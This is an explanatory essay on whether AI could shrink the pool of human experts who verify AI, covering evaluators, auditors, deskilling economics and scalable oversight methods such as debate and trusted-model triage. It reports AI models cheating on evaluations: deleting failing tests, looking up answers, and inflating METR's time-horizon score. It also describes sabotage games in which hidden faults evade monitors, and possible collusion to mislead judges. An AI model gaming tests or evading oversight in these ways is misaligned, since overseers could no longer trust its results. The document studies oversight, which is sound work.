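# Could a shrinking pool of human experts weaken independent checks on AI?

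## Who checks AI systems, and what skill the checking takes

Verification means determining whether a piece of work, a claim or a system's behaviour is correct and fit for use. Governments, AI companies, scientific journals and hospitals rely on skilled people to verify AI systems and their output. People learn this skill largely by practice, often on the same tasks that AI systems now perform. Some people therefore worry that AI could reduce the number of people able to check it while adding to the amount that needs checking. Others think this worry is misplaced because AI can also help with the checking or take it over.

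### Four kinds of checking

An evaluator tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. In an automated evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, and a program, often another AI model, grades the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is joint guidance for this work from nine countries and the European Union. The evaluator decides which ability to measure, picks a test that measures it, and adjusts prompts and settings on some of the questions until the model shows what it can do. The reported score comes from questions not used for tuning. The evaluator also reads transcripts of the model's work, especially failed or odd runs, because an average score can hide problems. For example, the model may have looked up the answers online or deleted a failing software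 test when the task was to fix the code, or a badly chosen prompt may have hidden an ability the model has.

This work takes skill in experimental design, statistics and programming, and enough knowledge of the subject to tell a right answer from one that only sounds right. When an AI model does the grading, the Network advises evaluators to compare a representative sample of its grades with human grades, so some people still need to be able to grade by hand.

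An evaluator's judgement can change a test result substantially. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). An evaluator who failed to notice the cheating would have published the larger number. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and miss an ability the model has, which may lead a company to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless.

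An auditor checks a developer's systems and practices against a stated standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors of the leading AI companies examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. They want the audit to cover the whole company because a model can cause harm even if it is only used internally, and a model that passed every test can still be stolen. The auditor needs expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and some risks require a specialist, for example in biological weapons. Few organisations have all this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to subcontract. The auditor also has to consider that the company may be lying. Of the four levels of assurance they define, only the highest would let an auditor rule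 out serious deception, and they concede that the top two are not yet feasible. Customers, insurers and government agencies rely on the audit instead of running their own tests, so an auditor's mistake affects them too.

Scientists who review research read the manuscript and, if they can get them, the data, code or proof behind it. They ask whether the methods could have produced the result and whether the conclusion follows. They must know the field well enough to notice what is missing, such as a control experiment nobody ran or a case a proof skips. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that reviewers acquire it through practice and cannot fully put it into words. An experienced reviewer may distrust a result because it looks too clean, before finding the reason. If the reviewer misses an error, it enters the literature and other researchers build on it.

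Professionals also oversee AI in daily use, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding, marks suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist reads the scan alongside the marks and overrides the wrong ones. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. The radiologist has to know both what a bleed looks like and how the tool tends to fail. A missed error can mean a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment for the patient. If nobody reviews the cases together, the same fault can harm many more patients.

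These jobs differ in how soon the checker learns of a mistake. A radiologist may learn within days, from the patient's condition, that a reading was wrong, while an auditor who wrongly clears a company may not find out for years, if at all. Since people improve their judgement by finding out where it failed, jobs with slow feedback are probably harder to learn.

### Two meanings of "independent"

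People who call for independent checks on AI usually mean institutional independence: the party under examination does not control the checker or provide the checker's livelihood. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, payment that does not depend on the findings, and no heavy reliance on one client's fees. (In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which they think may be too strict for a market with so few clients.)

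The METR test was only partly independent of OpenAI. METR is a separate organisation and ran its own set of tasks. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account, so OpenAI could have delayed the report.

A checker's errors are independent when they do not tend to fall on the same cases as the errors of whoever it checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of AI developers, means something close to this when it lists "robust methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment. An in-house chemist who works through a model's answer by hand may have independent errors despite having no institutional independence.

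The reverse case is easy to overlook. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models act as judges, choosing the better of two responses where the dataset already marked one as better. Three of the judges came from three competing companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. Their errors, however, had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones, and all three went wrong together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The standard adjustment for overlapping evidence is

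effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56 the answer is about 1.4. Three companies' judges in agreement supplied less evidence than two unrelated judges would have.

The correlation estimate rests on 400 examples, with only a few dozen errors per judge, and its plausible range is 0.42 to 0.68. The panel's majority vote was still right 93% of the time, the best of any panel that Hossain and colleagues tried on those examples. But because the judges' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. It is unclear whether choosing judges from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the most capable models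 (0.42 across companies, 0.40 within one).

A skilled person is an obvious choice to check an AI system because they are likely to make different errors. But a person who sees the system's answer first may repeat its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss problems it fails to flag.

### The pool of experts and the work it can cover

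The pool of people able to do this checking grows through training and shrinks through retirement, career changes and moves to AI developers. People who move to a developer are as skilled as before but no longer institutionally independent. The pool can also shrink without anyone leaving, when people still in the job lose the skill. A head count doesn't show this loss of verification capacity, which is the ability of people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated aid they usually have.

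Independence rules also reduce the number of available experts. Many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they propose barring shareholders from leading an audit but letting them take part if they disclose their holdings.

Whether a given number of experts is enough depends on the work. Brundage and colleagues make the point for auditors, where sufficiency turns on the number of clients and audits and on how broad and deep each audit is. Put as a ratio:

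coverage = experts × checks each can do ÷ checks needed.

An invented example shows how the terms interact.

| Situation | Experts able to check | Checks each can do in a year | Checks needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 20 | 200 | 100% |
| Two experts join; the work doubles | 12 | 20 | 400 | 60% |
| A tool doubles each expert's pace | 12 | 40 | 400 | 120% |
| Same tool, but four of the twelve have lost the skill | 8 | 40 | 400 | 80% |

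In the second row, the profession has grown by a fifth and could be at a record size, but coverage has dropped to 60%. The third row is the hopeful case, and the fourth shows how lost skill would change it. A payroll would still list twelve experts in the fourth row, so anyone who calculated coverage from the payroll would get 120%.

The ratio is useful only if it defines a check well. An expert who skims twice as many reports could be counted as doubling the middle term while catching fewer errors than before. The ratio must also cover only one kind of check, since a surplus of radiologists doesn't make up for a shortage of people who can audit a company's security.

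### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, signing a form is effective oversight only if it reduces harm.

Monitoring, on their account, requires that the relevant information reach the overseer in time and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that some workable action exist. In the CT example, one radiologist may have the scan on screen and overlook the bleed. Another may see it and mistake it for an image artefact. A third may read it correctly but lack the time or permission to overrule the tool. Any one of these gaps defeats the check,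 and a count of the hospital's radiologists would not reveal them.

They also distinguish three roles that an organisation may give its overseers. The least demanding is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A harder one is to detect errors in a system that appears to be working. The hardest is to rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so that person and machine together do better than either alone.

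The framework came out of a 2025 seminar and draws on earlier research. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it helped expose unclear responsibilities. This tested whether the framework is usable but didn't measure how often each precondition fails in practice. Several of the preconditions depend on expertise, and its authors call it a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. This is usually called deskilling, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work through which people develop it.

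### Bainbridge's ironies

The dilemma is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls had taken over the routine work. Her reasoning was roughly as follows.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The human operator keeps what is left over, chiefly watching the system and taking control when it fails.
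2. Skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may now be an inexperienced one.
3. The knowledge needed to diagnose a new fault develops only through use and through feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace it.
4. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job calls for more skill than usual.

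Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. She also asked how operators could judge a computer's decisions if the company had installed it because it decides better than they do. She thought they could do so only at a general level, by asking whether a decision looked acceptable.

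In the paper, she noted that former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and that there was concern that the plants relied on skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have." If so, trouble would come only after a period in which the arrangement seemed to work well. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

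How far this applies to AI is debatable. Bainbridge wrote about people who had seconds or minutes to act, and some of her evidence concerned the physical skill of controlling a process smoothly. A scientist can take a week to review a paper, and an auditor can ask for more documents. However, the steps in her argument about unused knowledge and missing feedback do not depend on speed, and recent writers have taken up those steps.

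The three positions below differ over which term of the coverage ratio will change most. The first is that automation reduces the number of experts who check it, by removing the work through which people gain and maintain expertise. The second is that AI tools will increase the number of checks each expert can do, fast enough for a smaller pool to cover more. The third is that AI can do the checking itself, which would make the number of human experts matter much less.

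## The argument that automation depletes the experts who check it

Bainbridge wrote about operators who lose their skill while watching a machine. Economists and AI researchers have since extended her argument to whole professions and added a reason employers would let this happen. The extended argument has four premises.

1. Checking work well takes expertise in that kind of work. (Empirical.)
2. People gain and keep this expertise mainly by doing the work. (Empirical.)
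3. AI takes over much of that work, while adding to the output that needs checking. (Empirical, and partly a forecast.)
4. Each employer gains by automating now and bears only part of the later loss of expertise, so employers will not pay enough to replace the lost practice. (Economic theory that rests on empirical claims about training costs and job changes.)

The conclusion is that people's ability to check AI's work weakens as the need for checking grows.

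How much expertise a check takes depends on the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from open-ended ones. A student who could never have factorised a large number can still check a computer's answer by multiplying the factors. Checking a proof is open-ended, because the reader has to follow every step and notice any missing case, which takes much the same competence as writing the proof. AI is most useful on open-ended tasks such as unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, so the premise that checking requires expertise is strongest where people have most reason to delegate. The paper also points to evidence that the least competent people are the worst judges of their own understanding, so a poorly trained checker may not realise that something needs a closer look.

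The premise also covers only one kind of skill. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people who stop practising probably get worse at evaluating output, but they may not lose judgement in the economists' sense, which is roughly the ability to decide which outcomes are worth having.

There is good evidence that practice matters. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. They also cite research showing that unused cognitive skills decay faster than unused physical ones. However, they conclude that no existing evidence isolates whether a change in routine practice alters someone's later ability to detect errors unaided, which the argument needs to establish. The practice also doesn't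 have to be ordinary paid work. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for some specific skills.

The work that AI takes over is often the work beginners learn on. In cybersecurity, this includes basic vulnerability scans, sorting support tickets and reading logs, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Matt Beane, who studies technology at work, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI speeds up senior programmers but can harm younger colleagues, who benefit from working with experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) formally models the same problem. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that earlier technologies did less damage of this kind, because cash machines and office software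 replaced particular tasks but left people other ways into the occupation.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that the work automation leaves for beginners to learn on is the hardest in the firm, because it consists of novel problems and judgements specific to the company. In the paper's model, a firm can still produce experts by making juniors do this work unaided, but it has to accept lower-quality output while they learn. Whether AI has already reduced entry-level hiring by much is disputed.

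### Why employers might not pay for the practice

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms underinvest in general training because workers can use the skills anywhere and may leave for a rival that paid nothing to train them. Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, describes how firms got around this by having trainees do useful work as they learned. A law firm could bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, recovering the cost of training before the associate could leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

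This doesn't happen in every occupation. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) presents a model in which the outcome depends on the ratio of the value a trained graduate produces with AI to the value AI produces alone. If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below that threshold, training becomes shorter because the employer has less knowledge left to trade for the apprentice's labour, and further advances in AI could end the apprenticeship altogether. The worry therefore applies to professions whose experts add less to what AI can do, since those whose experts add a great deal should keep training people without outside help.

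Even an employer who bears the whole loss might let skill decline. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation foresees the loss of skill but invests less in it because a better automated checker makes extra human skill less useful on ordinary days. Its expected costs can still fall overall, which would be a sensible saving if it has correctly accounted for the harm on days when the automated checker fails. The fourth premise matters because it gives a reason to think firms will cut more than is good for everyone else.

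### The race between two costs

The most detailed version of the argument comes from three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They give every task in the economy two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

Difficulty here means how many things a machine would have to measure to do the task well. Available knowledge includes published material and a company's private data. The time until the truth comes out can be milliseconds for a programming error that the computer reports, or years for an investment in a new company. The delay raises the cost of checking because somebody remains responsible for the result while an error could still be hidden. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the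 outcome. But experienced people also charge more, and checking becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

Firms automate a task when automation costs less than a person's wage. People check the result when checking costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. Catalini and colleagues derive two quantities from these thresholds. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that are affordable both to automate and to check.

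Suppose AI is cheaper than people on seven tasks out of ten, people can afford to check six of the ten, and four tasks meet both conditions. The verifiable share is then 0.4, and the measurability gap is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. But firms would have reason to run AI unchecked on three tasks in ten, not the one that the gap implies. The gap understates the problem because it subtracts all six checkable tasks, including two that AI doesn't do. The economists acknowledge this and say that the unchecked tasks drive the risk.

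They expect the gap to widen because computing power and data can grow quickly, whereas checking depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because they count a check as execution, not verification, once a machine can run it, as with an automatic software test. Verification therefore includes only the checks that machines cannot yet run. The definition doesn't determine how much work that leaves for people, so the size of the human bottleneck is an empirical question.

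### The missing junior loop

The part of the model that concerns the supply of experts is an equation for the stock of human experience:

dS/dt = δ · Te^γ · (Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ) − d·S

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The stock of experience that people can use to direct and check AI |
| dS/dt | The rate at which this stock grows or shrinks |
| Te | Share of time spent on formal study |
| Tm | Share of time spent on measurable work, the kind AI can take over |
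| Tsim | Share of time spent on simulated practice |
| σ | Fidelity of the simulation, from 0 (teaches nothing) to 1 (teaches as much as real work) |
| γ | Weight of study relative to practice, between 0 and 1 |
| δ | How much experience a given amount of study and practice produces |
| d | Share of the stock lost each year |

Everything before the minus sign is experience gained, and the last term is experience lost. Because the equation multiplies study by practice, people would gain no experience if practice fell to zero, however long they studied.

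As AI becomes cheaper than people, firms cut Tm. Fewer people then build up experience, so S falls. Because the formula for verification cost divides by S, every task becomes more expensive to check, and some become too expensive. The economists call this the missing junior loop.

An example with illustrative numbers shows the size and timing of the effect. Let γ = 0.4 and d = 0.05 a year. People at first spend 50% of their time on routine practice, 30% on directing and checking, and 20% on study. AI then cuts routine practice to 10% of their time, and the freed time goes into directing and checking. There is no simulated practice.

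The stock settles where gains equal losses. Since study, δ and d have not changed, they cancel out, and the new long-run stock as a fraction of the old one is

(0.1 ÷ 0.5)^0.6 ≈ 0.38.

Experience therefore falls by about 62% in the long run. The decline is slow because only 5% of the old stock disappears each year. After t years the fall is 62% × (1 − e^(−0.05t)).

If people instead spend the freed 0.4 of their time on simulated practice with a fidelity of 0.5, that practice counts as 0.2 of real practice. Total practice then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the long-run fall is about 26%.

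| Years after the cut | Fall in experience without simulation | Fall in experience with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 6% |
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 39% | 17% |
| Long run | 62% | 26% |

The fall matters most for work whose results take a long time to appear. If wages and the verification budget stay fixed, the longest delay at which people can still afford to check work is proportional to S. If they could once check work that took up to ten years to prove right or wrong, a 62% fall in S would lower the limit to 3.8 years.

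The slow start makes the argument hard to test. After five years the stock in the example has fallen by only 14%, so a survey of senior experts might find little wrong. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a similar delay in software, where a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030–2035. Good checking today is therefore weak evidence against the argument. It doesn't support the argument either, so proponents need an earlier sign, such as how well trainees perform without AI.

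### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues describe a second loop, which begins with people who are already experts. A lawyer who corrects an AI's draft contract, or a programmer who comments on its code, leaves a record of the error and how to fix it. Developers can train the next system on these records. In the model, the stock of knowledge available to AI grows partly through ordinary research and partly by β × Tnm, where Tnm is the time people spend on work that machines cannot yet measure, including checking, and β is the rate at which AI systems capture what those people do. As that knowledge grows, the cost to automate falls. The economists call this the codifier's curse, because experts help to automate their own work when they check AI's output.

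An individual expert has little reason to refuse to sell their knowledge, because somebody else usually has similar knowledge and will sell it. Refusing would lose the expert the fee without stopping the automation. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini said that the curse shows up first in software, where feedback is fastest, but also applies to legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage.

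The curse reduces the supply of checkers only if further automation removes more of the practice or makes the career less attractive to enter. It doesn't directly deplete anyone's expertise, since the lawyer knows as much after correcting the contract as before. The AI may also have stopped making that mistake, which leaves less to check. The economists leave the curse out of the simplified model they use for their proofs, so their formal result about shrinking experience depends only on the missing junior loop.

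They don't regard the outcome as inevitable. They recommend simulated practice, better tools for seeing what AI systems are doing, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails. They warn against having AI check AI, because the two may share blind spots. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that society can simply restrict AI to assisting people, because firms face competitive pressure to automate.

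### How overseeing AI could wear down the overseer

The missing junior loop takes decades. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a faster process in people who already supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer."

Someone who uses an agent has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than the user can read them, and keeps asking for approval. After enough requests, the user stops reading closely and relies on rough signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests. Because they do less of the work, the user also loses track of the situation, and their skills fade as Bainbridge described.

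Mitchell and colleagues then add a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. An alert overseer would reject a doubtful plan, but a tired one may approve it because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer less careful. This happens whenever training rewards approval and overseers approve plans that are wrong, even if no developer intends it.

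They call this loop "potential", and it remains a hypothesis. Their position paper draws on developers' own accounts, studies of overreliance on AI, and early evidence that skills decline. It also groups processes that differ in how easily they can be reversed. A tired reviewer recovers after a break, while someone who has lost a skill, or never learned it, needs training. Only the lack of skill reduces the supply of experts.

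This loop also conflicts with the codifier's curse, which depends on experts' corrections being good enough to train their replacements. Mitchell and colleagues worry that the feedback will be poor. Both could happen, in different jobs or at different times in the same job. But if feedback deteriorates, AI should become a worse substitute for experts, which would slow the curse. The danger would then be that firms keep using the AI because nobody notices it has got worse.

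Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise its actions, which is more demanding. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. These points suggest that adapting will be difficult, but they don't show that it will fail. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that tools are necessary but cannot cure fatigue or replace missing expertise.

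The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026), which gives its author's personal view, describes the same decline in attention and skill, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. It also raises a legal problem. European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by machines, and regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around this. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the evidence. Even if the law guarantees that authority, the reviewer may no longer recognise when to use it.

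The article also claims that better AI can weaken oversight. This may be true even if no more errors get through. Suppose an AI gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so two slip past. A better AI gets 2 cases in 100 wrong, but the reviewer, now out of practice, catches only 40% of the errors, so on average 1.2 slip past. The reviewer is half as effective, but the public is better off. If the better AI also leads the organisation to handle 200 cases instead of 100, 2.4 errors slip past, and the public is slightly worse off in total. The remaining errors may also be unusually serious.

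So weaker checkers alone don't establish the argument's conclusion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, and argues that automating AI research could widen or narrow it.

### What the model assumes

The missing junior loop holds in the model for any γ between 0 and 1 and any positive d, so only its size depends on measured values. If study counted for twice as much in the worked example (γ = 0.8), experience would fall by 28% in the long run instead of 62%. With γ = 0.2, it would fall by 72%. The size also depends on the form of the equation. For their proofs, Catalini and colleagues use a simpler version in which practice adds directly to the stock. In that version, if routine practice were the only input, the same cut would lower experience by 80%.

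The loss rate d affects only the speed of the decline. If d were 0.2 a year instead of 0.05, experience would fall by 54% in the first ten years, but the long-run fall would still be 62%. This single rate covers both retirement, which takes decades to replace a profession, and forgetting, which may take months. The right value therefore depends on whether automation mainly threatens the recruitment of new experts or the skills of existing ones.

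A less visible assumption is that people learn nothing from directing and checking AI. The time they spend on this, Tnm, is not in the equation for experience. This assumption is strong, since reviewing other people's work is a normal part of professional training. It is easy to relax by adding a term θ·Tnm to practice, where θ is how much an hour of directing and checking teaches compared with an hour of doing the work. In the worked example without simulation, Tnm rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while routine practice falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

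| How much an hour of checking teaches, compared with an hour of doing (θ) | Long-run fall in experience |
|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 62% |
| A quarter as much (0.25) | 36% |
| Half as much (0.5) | 20% |
| Just as much (1) | 0% |

θ may therefore matter more than anything else in the argument, and it probably varies a lot between jobs. A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the AI's, and soon finds out which was right, may learn nearly as much as by doing the work. Someone who clicks "approve" forty times an hour probably learns very little. Gan and Gan describe a model by Singh and colleagues (2026) in which firms can give up some current output to keep workers engaged, which builds the skill those workers need when the AI fails. If that is right, employers can influence θ by how they organise the work.

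The example also assumes that people who stop doing routine work spend the freed time on checking. The economists measure the capacity to direct and check AI as experience multiplied by the time spent on that work. Even if checking builds no experience, capacity in the example more than doubles when the time is first freed, takes about fifty years to fall below its starting level, and ends up only 11% lower in the long run. If firms instead stop hiring juniors and the time spent checking stays the same, capacity falls by the full 62%.

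However, multiplying reviewers' experience by their time may overestimate how much they can check. It treats two hours from a half-trained reviewer as equal to one hour from an expert, which is often false for open-ended checks. For example, if reviewers do not know enough to see a gap in a proof, they will not find it with more people or more time.

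## The argument that AI tools let fewer experts check more

People who hold the second position can accept that experts lose skill when they stop practising, but they dispute how much expert time a check has to take. They start from the claim that judging work is often easier than producing it, as when someone checks a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Leike, Krueger and colleagues made this claim an explicit assumption of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early plan for training AI on tasks that people cannot easily demonstrate.

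Proponents also say that AI can narrow what the person has to judge. A mathematician who receives a forty-page proof normally has to read all of it. If an AI system points to a doubtful step on page 12, the mathematician can start by checking whether that step follows. When most of the work is finding the mistake, this could save most of the time.

These AI tools affect the coverage ratio by either increasing the number of checks each expert can do or reducing the number that need an expert. Researchers call the methods scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI work they could not judge well alone.

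### How the methods work

In the simplest method, critique, one model does the work, then a second model (or the same one again) lists specific faults and where they are. A person decides whether each alleged fault is real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues developed the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). A critique can miss real faults or invent false ones, and the person needs enough knowledge to reject the invented faults.

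*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers already used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review of it, and 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. But they don't show that it fails to help, because developers with the most code to review may be the ones who turn to AI.

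In a debate, two models defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a model defending a false answer would eventually have to make some small false claim, which its opponent could point out and the judge could settle. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tried this with human judges, who answered questions about a text that only the debating models could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% with no help.

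A third method splits a task into parts that are easier to check, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suggested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). To check a company's accounts, for example, one AI assistant could match payments to invoices while another recalculated the totals. An accountant would check samples of both assistants' work and then judge whether the accounts as a whole are sound. That last judgment is the hardest to delegate, because a fraud may consist of entries that each look normal.

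Mathematics is an extreme case of splitting. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calls the checking of proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive". If the AI writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Epoch used this approach for 68 open problems. Fifty already had formal statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed those 18 and found no errors, but warned that they were not Lean experts and might have missed some. So people had much less to check, but the checking still required a specialist.

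The last method is triage, in which a machine sorts the work and experts review only the doubtful cases. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues adapted triage to AI oversight in *AI Control* (2023). In their version, a weaker but trusted model rates how suspicious a stronger model's code is, and people audit the most suspicious pieces.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty and an expert catches 90% of the faults in whatever they read. An expert who read everything would find 45 faults. If an AI filter flagged 100 pieces, including 40 of the faulty ones, and the expert read only those, they would find 36. Triage is attractive because the expert finds 80% as many faults for a tenth of the reading, but the danger is that the expert never reads the 10 faulty pieces the filter missed.

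However, ten faults remain among the 900 unflagged pieces, which nobody reads. The expert could test the filter by reading a random 100 of them, but about a third of the time would find none of the ten. An organisation that relies on triage therefore has to keep sampling the unflagged pieces for a long time to learn how much the filter misses, and this sampling uses up some of the time that triage saved.

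### Debate when the models outgrow the judge

The case for these methods depends on whether they still work when the AI is more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using AI models in every role, including the judge's. Two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third, which could not see the debaters' source material, read the transcript and chose an answer.

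As a measure of general ability they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess:

chance that the weaker model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap in rating ÷ 400)).

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker model should win about one comparison in eleven.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, but more capable judges picked the right answer more often. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither the debaters' ability nor the judge's made much difference. The first finding is encouraging because it suggests that a persuasive model doesn't necessarily mislead a weaker judge. The second suggests that replacing experts with less skilled judges could make the checks less accurate.

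Engels and colleagues then used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed across larger gaps. They allowed oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of stages, debate succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who flipped a coin. Under their assumptions, a single debate across the same gap would do no better, because the estimate already uses the best number of stages. The estimate falls towards 50% as the gap widens.

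Other kinds of oversight did worse. In one game, a model hid a malicious fault in a program and another model looked for it. Oversight succeeded an estimated 10% of the time at the same gap. More capable attackers won more often mainly because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work, and their faults were no harder to spot.

These projections come from simplified games with older models and AI judges. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to act as opponents, whereas real systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. A human specialist could do better than the AI judges by knowing something about the subject that the debaters cannot talk them out of. The projections are still a reason not to assume that a method that works across a small gap will work across a large one.

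### When a person and an AI do better together

An AI tool can help a person without making the pair better than the AI alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

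*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that most of those experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. But AI has since come to outperform people on more tasks. The paper cites a 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The comparison was harsh on the physicians because the cases were unusually difficult and the researchers barred the physicians from searching online or asking colleagues. Even so, it shows how hard it can be for a person working with AI to outperform the AI alone. A physician who went from 20% to 60% with the system's help would have tripled their accuracy but still done worse on those cases than the system alone.

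A little arithmetic explains why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time. The person wrongly overrules it in a fraction *w* of the cases it gets right, and puts right a fraction *r* of the cases it gets wrong. The person improves the result only if

(1 − a) × r > a × w.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers, the pair loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. The person must then correct 45% of the AI's mistakes for the pair to match the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same person makes the result worse even by correcting every mistake, because wrongly overruling correct answers loses 4.9 points and correcting mistakes can gain only 2.

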